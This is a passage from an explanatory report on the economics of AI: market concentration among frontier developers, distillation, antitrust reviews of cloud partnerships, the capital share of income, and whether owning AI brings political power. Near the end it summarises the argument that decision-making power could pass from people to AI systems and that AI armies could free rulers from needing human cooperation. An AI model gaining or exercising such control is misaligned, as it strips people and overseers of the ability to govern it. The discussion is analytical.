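| $40 billion | 2 | $44.4 billion | $25.0 billion |

Rising costs do not reduce the number of firms if the market grows equally fast, because *N* depends only on the ratio of *V* to *F*. If *V* stayed constant while *F* grew 2.4-fold a year, as frontier training costs do, a market with 19 firms would have room for only one after five years. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. Anthropic's computing bill grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but a single quarter is weak evidence, and expensive short-term contracts explain part of the change.

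The result also depends on how firms compete. In what economists call Bertrand competition, firms sell identical products and compete on price, so each undercuts the others until the price equals *c*. No firm then recovers its fixed cost, and in the long run only one can survive. A price war among many developers is therefore not evidence that many will remain.

An established developer may also be able to keep newcomers out. In a model from *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a second developer sees the first one's licence fee before deciding whether to pay a fixed entry cost. It enters only if it would win the customer and earn more than that cost. Under certain conditions, when the entry cost is neither very low nor very high, the first developer does best by keeping the second out.

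In the entry model, having fewer firms can be better overall because each firm must pay the same fixed cost. If that cost is $10 billion, customers and firms together would be better off with two or three firms than with five. But the model does not account for the new ideas that rival laboratories might have, or any political power that a dominant company might gain.

### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

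Firms choose part of *F*, although the discussion so far has treated it as set by technology. The economist John Sutton made this point in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A factory has a minimum price, but a firm can spend as much as it likes on research or advertising to win customers from rivals. The larger the market, the more a lead in quality is worth, so firms spend more to get one. The resulting rise in fixed costs can keep market growth from making room for new firms.

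*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) works through a numerical example. As long as firms pay only the minimum fixed cost, the number of firms is the square root of the ratio of market size to that cost. With a minimum cost of 101, firms start to spend more than the minimum when the market reaches 1,000, when there are about three of them. As the market grows further, the number of firms slowly falls. Customers still gain, because quality rises much faster than price.

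Data from other industries fit the theory fairly well. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets where firms do and do not compete through such spending. Minimum concentration was higher where they did, and it fell more slowly as the market grew.

AI developers behave much as Sutton's theory predicts. When training gets cheaper, the leaders spend the savings, and additional money, on better models. It therefore becomes cheaper for a newcomer to match last year's quality but more expensive to join the frontier. The number of developers that can survive depends on how much more customers will pay for the best model.

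### DeepSeek and the price of following

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that expensive pre-training gives a company no lasting protection. Grogan's main example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 matched or exceeded the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of less than $6 million.

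The arithmetic makes that figure believable for a single run. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion process any one token. It trained the base model on about 22 tokens per parameter, or nearly 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's final training run would take 2.3 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, which would cost about $4.6 million at $2 an hour. Experiments add to that cost. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, that computing cost roughly $25 million to $60 million in total, excluding staff.

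DeepSeek's $6 million is the cost of reaching a level that OpenAI had already reached. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was forecasting what leaders would spend to go further when he said frontier runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. R1 is therefore strong evidence that followers can enter cheaply but weak evidence that the frontier is cheap, and Grogan goes too far in calling the difference between the two figures a refutation of the whole cost argument.

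Followers save money partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of taking 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each answer had 1,000 tokens and cost $10 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-4o in late 2024, the exchanges would have cost about $130,000. Even if the answers were ten times as long, the cost would be around 1% of MiniMax's yearly bill for research computing.

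Nobody has measured how much of a follower's ability comes from distillation. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. They treat this as weak evidence of distillation, because the model could have learned it from AI-written text on the web.

Sutton's theory changes if firms can learn from each other. Senyuta and Žigić (2012), in *Managing Spillovers*, assume that a firm's product contains all its own improvements and a fraction *β* of every rival's. A second number, *α*, sets how steeply the cost of quality rises. As the market grows without limit, the number of firms approaches the solution of:

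*Nα*(1 + (*N* − 1)*β*) = 2(*N* − 1)²(1 − *β*)

If *α* is 2, so that doubling quality costs four times as much, the equation gives these results:

| Fraction of rivals' improvements that a firm gets free | Most firms an unlimited market can hold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% or more | No limit |

Distillation, published research and staff who change employers all raise *β*, which may be why so many developers have come close to the leaders. But Senyuta and Žigić show that firms may respond by paying to protect their knowledge, which makes the market concentrated again. AI developers already keep their training methods secret, but they can't protect a model's answers as easily because they sell those answers.

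### What open-weight models do to the market

Any cloud company may host an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price of using it towards the cost of inference. The developer of a closed model can then charge more than that price only to the extent that its model is better. This protects customers from monopoly prices even if one company leads.

Open-weight models also shrink the market from which frontier developers recover their costs. If they removed three-quarters of the $400 billion market in the example above, a fixed cost of $10 billion would leave room for two frontier developers instead of five. Strong free models can therefore increase the number of usable models while reducing the number of companies at the frontier.

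Some developers don't need to recover the fixed cost by selling the model. Meta earns its money from advertising. Korinek and Vipra attribute its decision to give away its Llama models partly to this and partly to its late start, which left it with a model that few people would have paid for. DeepSeek belongs to an investment firm. Such developers can stay in a market that the entry model predicts they would leave, for as long as their owners are willing to fund them.

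### Prices, newcomers and departures

Korinek and Vipra judge the strength of competition in 2024 by a public ranking, LMSYS, in which users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The scores work like chess ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference in scores ÷ 400))

In November 2024 the two best models, from OpenAI and Google, were only 37 rating points apart, which meant users would have preferred OpenAI's answer about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the price of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of inference. Korinek and Vipra considered the market close to Bertrand competition.

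By 2026 the description no longer fitted Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on computing and infrastructure, including research, so customers were paying at least 72% more than the cost of inference computing. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by only about 3%. These figures are also hard to reconcile with Grogan's claim that models have become a commodity, since customers who could download a capable model for free still paid Anthropic $17 billion in three months.

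Newcomers have reached the frontier too. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model placed it third among developers in the ranking. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. That condition is hard to meet, and recent entrants tend to be companies that can meet it, such as Amazon with its model Ergo.

Smaller companies have been leaving the market. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra link these deals to the rising cost of competing. They compare the market to the early years of online platforms, when many firms accepted losses in the hope of becoming the one that survived. If investors are funding AI developers in the same hope,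 there are more developers today than the market can support in the long run.

### Users' data, scarce staff and AI that speeds up research

Besides the advantage from fixed costs, a large developer can train on its users' conversations, which could improve the model and attract still more users. Korinek and Vipra doubt that this will decide the market, because user data is not the main source of better quality. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that the effect can even favour a firm that is behind, if each additional batch of data helps much less than the one before.

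Public data may matter more to newcomers. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. A company that starts gathering text now finds less of the web open than early developers did.

Newcomers also pay more for staff because they usually have to hire people away from the leading companies. It takes years to learn how to build a frontier model, and people who know how tend to prefer employers with large clusters and skilled colleagues. Customers are also slow to leave a product they know, and paying a flat monthly fee for it discourages them from paying for a second one.

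The mechanism that could concentrate the market most is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with the best internal model can use it to write code and do research, and so build the next model sooner. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the developer's lead grows with each round. Competitors would catch up more easily if the developer sold them access to the same model, but it could keep its best model to itself for months. Unlike a cost advantage, such a lead could leave one company dominant even in a market large enough to support ten.

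### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of all firms' squared percentage market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. American agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index.

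Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each stage of the AI supply chain:

| Market | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | Not given | About 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on the OpenRouter platform, July 2026 | 19% | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud services, 2025 | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7 |
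| Fast memory for AI chips | About 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips to memory | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% | About 10,000 | 1 |

By these figures, developers are the least concentrated part of the supply chain, and cloud companies are somewhat more concentrated. Neither group reaches the threshold, whereas chipmaking is severely concentrated.

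The developer figure of 490 is weak evidence about market power, however, because it counts releases equally, whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. OpenRouter measures use, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity there. But the service is for people who want to switch between models, so it probably attracts the customers least tied to one developer.

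A count of models can miss a dominant seller. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. These three shares alone give an index of 2,470. Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, and treating the two as one supplier raises the index to 4,810. The market has changed greatly since then, so this figure can't show how concentrated sales are now.

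Grouping developers by country also changes the result, so a government may count only two suppliers in a market where a customer counts twenty. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data for 2025, and American ones released 68. The index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, although the last figure is based on only 23 models.

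### What competition authorities have found

Authorities have paid most attention to the ties between developers and cloud companies. A cloud company that invests in a developer might refuse to sell computing power to that developer's rivals, or use its position as a supplier to weaken a developer it competes with. Korinek and Vipra note that such ties can also benefit customers, because the final price is higher when two companies in a chain each add a profit margin than when one company does both jobs.

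In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment at more than $20 billion and noted that all three cloud companies also develop their own models. According to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025), the agency's staff found that the agreements give the cloud companies varying rights to consultation, control and exclusivity.

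According to Tech Monitor's summary, the staff were concerned that the partnerships could restrict other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for the partners to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) does not assess whether anyone broke the law, and its evidence mostly ends in September 2024. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each signed up several more suppliers. The largest developers are therefore at less risk of depending on one cloud company, but small developers have less to offer a second supplier.

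Marciniak (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that European competition authorities have named similar risks. Marciniak accepts that open-weight models, rented computing and cheaper inference make entry easier, but points out that newcomers still depend on the same chips, clouds and distribution platforms.

In an inquiry into the whole cloud market, a group at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft and Amazon together receive up to 70% of British customers' spending on cloud services, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. At 70%, even an equal split would give a concentration index of 2,450 from these two companies alone, well above the worldwide figure of 1,410. The group thought AI had so far had little effect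 on competition between cloud providers but would have more in future, City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance* reports.

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* ended in July 2025 by recommending that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue this for cloud services for the time being. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls the decision a surprise. Tech Policy Press reports that the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments from the two companies and announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software. The commitments concern the fees for moving data out of a cloud and how well different clouds work together. They may help a developer change suppliers, but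 they place no limits on a cloud company that invests in one developer while competing with others.

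## Whether AI raises the income of capital owners

Even if many companies compete to sell AI, it could move income from workers to the people who own capital, such as companies, chips and buildings. AI systems can do work that employers now pay people to do, and the money saved might go to whoever owns the systems. Economists have long asked whether machines in general shift income in this way, and the answer depends largely on how easily capital can replace labour.

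### Rate of return, capital share and economies of scale

"Rising returns to capital" can mean a higher rate of return, a higher capital share or economies of scale. The rate of return is the yearly income from capital divided by the value of that capital. The capital share is the fraction of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Economies of scale may limit the number of AI developers, but they do not by themselves determine how a country's income divides between owners and workers.

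The rate of return and the capital share are connected:

capital share = rate of return × (value of capital ÷ yearly income)

If a country's capital is worth five years of national income and earns 6% a year, capital owners receive 30% of that income. If capital grows to eight years of income and its return drops to 5%, their share rises to 40%, although each dollar they have invested earns less.

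### The elasticity of substitution

As capital accumulates, its return normally falls. Capital's share of income rises only if the return falls more slowly than the ratio of capital to income rises. Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is 0.5.

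Economists often describe total output with the CES production function (CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

output = [*a* × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour, and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. If firms pay for capital and labour according to what the last unit of each adds to output, income divides like this:

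capital share ÷ labour share = [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × (*K* ÷ *L*)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose capital and labour start with equal shares of income, and capital per worker then rises fourfold. If σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's falls from 1 to 1/4 and capital's share falls to 20%. If σ = 2, the exponent is 1/2, so the ratio rises to 2 and capital's share rises to 67%.

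| σ | Capital share after the rise | Change in rate of return | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | −84% | +156% |
| 1 | 50% | −50% | +100% |
| 2 | 67% | −25% | +50% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 80% | None | None |

With σ = 2, quadrupling capital lowers its rate of return by a quarter, so capital income triples. Wages also rise by half. Total output grows to 2.25 times its starting level, which is more than wages grow but less than capital income does, so capital's share of income rises and workers' share falls.

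### What economists have measured

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) drew wide attention to σ. Piketty found that in rich countries the capital share and the value of capital relative to income had risen together in recent decades. In *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2015), he accepts that the standard model can explain this only if σ is somewhat above 1, but he prefers other explanations, especially changes in property prices and bargaining power. In a passage that Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2015) quotes, he names weaker trade unions and globalisation.

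Most estimates of σ are below 1. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) cites a survey of 31 sources, only five of which put it above 1. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average is 0.9, but correcting for weaknesses in method and for publication bias, the tendency of some results to get published more easily than others, lowers it to 0.3.

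If σ were 0.3 and nothing else changed, a fourfold rise in capital per worker would cut the capital share from 50% to about 4%. Capital per worker has grown many times over since the Industrial Revolution without such a collapse. The usual explanation is that new technology has let each worker use more capital, so labour has in effect grown too.

Rognlie also disputes that the accumulation of machines explains the recent rise in the capital share. In the G7 countries, housing's share of private income rose from about 3% to 9% between 1948 and 2010, while the share going to all other capital fell from 23% to 20%. The overall rise therefore came from housing costs and had little to do with machines replacing workers.

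These figures are net of depreciation, the yearly loss in value as capital wears out or becomes outdated. Rognlie gives the example of an industry that runs on short-lived software. Its gross capital share is high because software handles most of the production, but its net capital share may be low because the owners must keep paying engineers to replace the software. Net income is therefore the better measure of what owners can spend.

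Depreciation also makes it harder for accumulation to raise the capital share. If a machine loses 5% of its value a year and its gross return falls from 10% to 8%, its net return falls from 5% to 3%. The gross return has fallen by 20%, but the net return has fallen by 40%. Rognlie calculates that the net σ for the American economy in 2013 was about 0.74 times the gross σ. The gross σ would therefore have to exceed about 1.35 for accumulation to raise the net capital share, and only two of the 31 sources give a value that high.

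### Why AI might raise σ

Past estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, describe capital that needs people to operate it, so adding more tools without more workers is of little use. But σ depends on technology, and studies that Rognlie cites already put it as high as 1.58 for computers, compared with 0.93 for equipment and 0.28 for buildings and other structures.

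In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz consider the extreme case of a machine that can replace a worker completely. At first, each additional machine lowers wages and raises the income of traditional capital, as an additional worker would. In the long run, firms can build as many of these machines as they like, so labour is no longer scarce.

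Wages then depend on the price of the machines. Suppose a machine that does one person's job costs $100,000, loses 30% of its value each year and has to earn its owner a 5% annual return. An employer would pay a person at most $35,000 a year, plus what the machine's electricity would have cost. If the machine's price fell to $10,000, the limit would fall to $3,500 plus electricity.

Owners of the machines would not necessarily become rich, because competitors could build more machines. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the long-run gains would go to the owners of things nobody can produce more of, such as land. Governments could tax those gains without discouraging production, because a tax does not reduce the amount of land.

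### Could labour's share fall to zero?

In 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied this reasoning to Piketty's theory in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They argue that capital accumulation used to correct itself, because more capital lowered the rate of return and raised wages. They think advanced AI and robots will remove this correction, so that nearly all income eventually goes to capital owners.

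Their evidence about the past includes the kinds of inventions people have made. If a hundred workers and a thousand robots did the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. But most innovations save labour, which suggests that labour has been the scarcer input.

Trammell and Patel's forecast requires that people stop being a bottleneck in production. Suppose a service takes an hour of AI work and an hour of human work, and each costs $50. If the AI's price falls to $5 and the service still needs the human hour, labour's share of the cost rises from 50% to 91%. Partial automation can therefore increase labour's share, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. Barr (2026), a US Federal Reserve governor, raises the possibility in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that AI might make workers more productive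 and help those on low and middle incomes most. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a reply to Trammell and Patel's essay, describes a large potential upside in content but says this may be wishful thinking.

Trammell and Patel answer that AI does not have to take every job. Customers only need to accept machine-made alternatives as reasonable substitutes, rather than shift their spending to whatever people still make. They add that if wages keep rising, building machines to replace the remaining workers becomes increasingly profitable. This is a good argument that bottlenecks will shrink, but it does not show how much people will pay for human care, company or performance when everything else is cheap.

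Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. People save only if the return on capital covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Unless capital replaces labour perfectly, labour's share approaches zero only if capital keeps accumulating, which requires the return to stay above that level however much capital already exists.

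The CES formula shows how much this condition matters. With σ = 2 and equal starting shares, the gross return never falls below half its starting level. Suppose it starts at 40%, and savers want 3% a year after depreciation:

- If capital loses 5% of its value a year, it has to earn 8%. The return never falls below 20%, so accumulation continues and the capital share approaches 100%.
- If capital loses 30% a year, it has to earn 33%. The return reaches that level once capital per worker has grown about 2.4-fold, and accumulation stops with a capital share of 61%.

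Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could lose value at the faster rate, because the progress that makes machines better at replacing workers also makes last year's machines outdated. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a 2020 study that put GPU depreciation at 30% a year, close to the 28% that Cottier and colleagues assume.

This is a strong objection to a capital share of 100%, but it probably overstates how much depreciation slows the growth of computing power. An outdated chip still performs as many operations as before, and its owner can replace it for less money. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025 despite this loss of value. Buildings and power lines also last much longer than chips. A capital share of 61% would still be a large increase from the historical range of 20 to 40% that Trammell and Patel give for developed countries.

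A shortage of land or minerals for robots and data centres could also stop capital accumulation. Trammell and Patel think this is a long way off, because owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income and there are few signs of that share rising.

### Gross and net income from AI chips

Chips depreciate quickly, so their owners' income looks larger than it is when depreciation is left out. Suppose $100 worth of chips earns $40 a year after running costs and loses $30 of its value. The gross return is 40%, but the net return is only 10%. If new data centres increase the supply of computing and cut the chips' earnings by a fifth, to $32, the gross return falls to 32% and the net return to 2%.

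The effect on the capital share can be just as large. If all capital in an economy lost 30% of its value a year and earned 5% after depreciation, and the gross capital share were 40%, Rognlie's formula implies that additional saving would raise the net capital share only if σ exceeded 4.6.

That threshold applies when people save more and buy more machines at the same price. If machines become cheaper while the required return stays the same, the gross and net capital shares both rise whenever the gross σ exceeds 1. AI fits the second case better because the price of computation falls every year.

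As computation has become cheaper, buyers have so far spent more on it in total, which suggests that demand is still far from satisfied. Trammell and Patel illustrate the alternative with oases in a desert. An owner who digs another well earns more, but if every owner does so, water becomes so cheap that they all earn less. AI is still a small part of the economy, so its present growth cannot show whether the same would eventually happen to computation.

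### The labour share in 2026

Workers' share of American business income is at a record low, but the decline began long before today's AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share outside farming at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

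The decline in the labor share has recently sped up. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the share fell by 1.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), or about 0.9 percentage points. The average decline since 2000 is about 0.4 points a year. Over the same twelve months, output per hour rose 2.1%, while hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation.

This would fit an economy in which AI was starting to replace workers. But if AI were already replacing them on a large scale, output per hour would probably be growing unusually fast. It has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947. A single year is also a short period for judging a series that the agency revises. *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave the figure first published for that quarter, before the agency revised its data back to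 2021.

The size of the long decline in the labour share depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed, whose income is partly pay for work and partly a return on their tools and premises. The Bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees. Rognlie cites research showing that this assumption probably exaggerates the decline. A broader measure avoids the assumption by counting only employees' pay and benefits. These made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which they make up less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

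Both measures are gross, so they count depreciation as income from capital. If American companies owned $1 trillion of AI hardware that lost 30% of its value a year, depreciation would come to $300 billion, or about 1% of the country's output. That would lower the measured labour share without giving owners anything extra to spend.

### Work inside AI laboratories

AI developers have handed more of their work to AI than most employers have. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

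These figures support the premise that AI can take over skilled work, but to estimate σ, economists would also need to know how the laboratories changed their mix of staff and computing as the relative cost of the two changed. If the remaining human work is essential, researchers may become more valuable as AI does more of the other work.

MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on research computing than on staff. They need the computing partly to train larger models, which people could never have done by hand, so the higher spending doesn't prove that computing has replaced researchers.

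### Who has profited so far

Nvidia, which supplies the chips, has earned far more than the developers who use them. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of 56 percent, in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, The Next Web reported. Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI and a much smaller operating loss.

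Investors in OpenAI are therefore paying for part of its customers' AI use and for research that may bring in money later. They could still profit if the company's value rises, but its current operations do not give them an income. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have usually kept only a small part of the gains. People who bought and sold goods, for example, gained more from railways than the railways' engineers and owners did.

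Nvidia's profits also have a different source from the one in the CES example. The company can charge far more than its costs because competitors have not matched its products. It does not need a huge stock of machines to earn this income, since it designs chips and pays TSMC to make them. Korinek and Stiglitz call such income a surplus for innovators and treat it as a cause of inequality separate from changes in the value of labour and capital.

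Such profits can raise the capital share even if σ is below 1. Rognlie found that they explain most of the fall and later recovery of the capital share in American companies since the Second World War, while the amount of capital explains little. So Nvidia's results are good evidence that some shareholders gain from AI, but not that capital is replacing labour. Better chips from competitors could reduce Nvidia's profits without restoring any income to workers.

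Crosby reports that American corporate profits across all industries rose by 9% between the first and second quarters of 2026. This figure does not separate the effect of AI from other causes.

### From a higher capital share to more unequal wealth

An increase in capital's share of income raises inequality only if people own unequal amounts of capital. If every citizen owned the same number of shares in every company, everyone would receive the same amount even if all income went to capital. According to figures that Trammell and Patel cite, the wealthiest 1% of Americans held 54% of the listed shares that households owned in 2023, and the poorer half held 1%. Any extra dividends paid to households would be divided in the same proportions.

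How much people gain also depends on the kind of capital they own. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation, because they do not help to make computers, robots or energy. Shares in companies should gain more, and shares in private AI companies perhaps the most.

For wealth to become steadily more unequal, some people must also keep saving more or earning higher returns than others. If two equal fortunes grow at 7% and 5% a year, the first will be 1.8 times as large as the second after 30 years. Rich people have tended to save more, and they can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. The share of American corporate capital in privately held firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. Rich investors' advantage could shrink if AI companies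 list their shares, as Anthropic plans to do.

Piketty rejects the common reading of his book as mainly claiming that wealth becomes more unequal whenever the rate of return, *r*, exceeds the economy's growth rate, *g*. If *r* is 5% and *g* is 1%, a family has to reinvest only a fifth of its capital income for its wealth to grow as fast as the economy. This is also true in a country where every family owns the same amount.

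Inequality arises because families differ in luck, saving and number of heirs, and those differences last longer when the gap between the return on capital (*r*) and economic growth (*g*) is larger. In one of Piketty's simulations, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the top 1%'s share of wealth from about 20–30% to 50–60%. These shares are theoretical long-run levels, which real economies might take generations to approach.

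AI could widen the gap between *r* and *g* without changing the capital share. In a model that Rognlie takes from Piketty, people save a fixed fraction of income, and the ratio of capital to income equals that fraction divided by *g*. With a net σ of 1, the capital share stays constant and *r* rises in proportion to *g*. If AI raised growth from 2.5% to 3.5%, *r* would rise from 7.5% to 10.5%, and the gap would widen from 5 to 7 percentage points. But people might well change how much they save, which would alter the result.

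Today's rich may also not own the capital that becomes valuable. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, which existing owners may not recognise or be able to buy in time. The founders of successful AI companies have already become rich by owning new capital of this kind. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover among the rich to end once AI systems, which people can own and inherit, take over the work of entrepreneurs.

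Taxes could prevent a higher capital share from making wealth or spending more unequal. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, which they think should be worldwide because owners could move their investments out of any one country that taxed them heavily. Albrecht replies that savers can also escape a tax by saving less. If savers require a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax on capital income means that investments must earn 5% before tax. Firms then use less capital, and wages fall.

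Albrecht's objection weakens as wages become a smaller part of income, and a government could return the tax revenue to workers. The objection also assumes that savers will not accept a lower return, which Albrecht concedes may be wrong. A land tax avoids the problem, but at today's prices it could not raise more than landowners earn. A consumption tax could raise more without discouraging saving, provided its rate stayed the same from year to year. It would limit differences in what people can spend, but a flat rate would not stop capital ownership from becoming more concentrated.

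## Whether owning AI capital brings political power

Governments could tax the owners of AI capital and share out the money, but they would need a reason to do so. Several writers argue that AI will weaken that reason, because governments look after people partly out of need for them. The argument has five steps:

1. Rulers and owners have needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
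2. That need gave ordinary people bargaining power, which helped them win wages, schools and votes.
3. AI and robots will do most of the work, so rulers and owners will need people much less.
4. Only a few people and organisations own the AI systems, chips and data centres.
5. Power will therefore concentrate in those owners, or in the governments that tax and control them.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) gave an early version of the argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all the work people are paid for. L Rudolf L is the pen name of Rudolf Laine, who reworked the essay with Luke Drago for *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), so the two works are not independent statements of the argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about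 the economy and the state, and extends it to culture.

### Who would gain

L Rudolf L expects people who already own a lot of capital when AI starts replacing workers to keep a permanent advantage. Money often cannot buy exceptional talent today, because such talent is rare, hard to recognise and often not for sale. A talented AI system can be copied for anyone who can pay for the chips, so money would buy results more reliably. The essay does not predict general poverty. If American billionaires' wealth doubled about 16 times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. L Rudolf L fears a static society in which people without capital can no longer change anything important.

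Drago and Laine focus more on organisations. They expect AI companies to become "the new rentiers", living on payments from everyone who uses their systems, while governments live on taxes from those companies. Owners of land and energy would also do well.

Kulveit and colleagues think that power may pass to AI systems instead of a human elite. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for people to make them, and the same may be true of governments. Owners might then keep their legal title but lose control. If this is right, taking wealth from the rich would not solve the problem, because the rich would not be in charge either.

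### Usefulness and bargaining power

Drago and Laine support the link between usefulness and power with an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite, who fought in chariots, could have bronze weapons, and they dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of ordinary men. Power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

The feudal period is harder to fit into the argument. Peasants grew nearly all the food, so their lords needed them at least as much as modern employers need workers, yet most peasants had few rights. Being useful therefore does not secure rights unless people can also withhold their work, for example by striking or changing employers, and those in power gain from treating them well. L Rudolf L's account allows for this, because it holds that after the Industrial Revolution a state became stronger if it had skilled workers,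 prosperous customers and scientists who were free to work, whereas a feudal ruler gained more by exploiting illiterate peasants.

The same essay gives two other reasons why states came to care more about people: moral change since the Enlightenment, and the wealth and technology that made help affordable. AI would add to the wealth. L Rudolf L does not estimate how much each reason contributed, but if moral change contributed most, people could lose much of their economic value and still keep their rights.

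The role of taxation is also disputed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. The review *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* doubts that this link between taxation and representation is crucial. The treatment of pensioners gives some reason to share that doubt, since democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote, even though most no longer work.

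But votes count only if officials and soldiers respect the result. A ruler who wants to ignore an election today needs the cooperation of many people. L Rudolf L points out that a ruler with an AI army would need far fewer, although limits on what the army is allowed to do could also be written into code that is hard to override. Replacing soldiers and police with AI is therefore probably a greater threat to democracy than replacing taxpayers.

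### The comparison with oil-rich states

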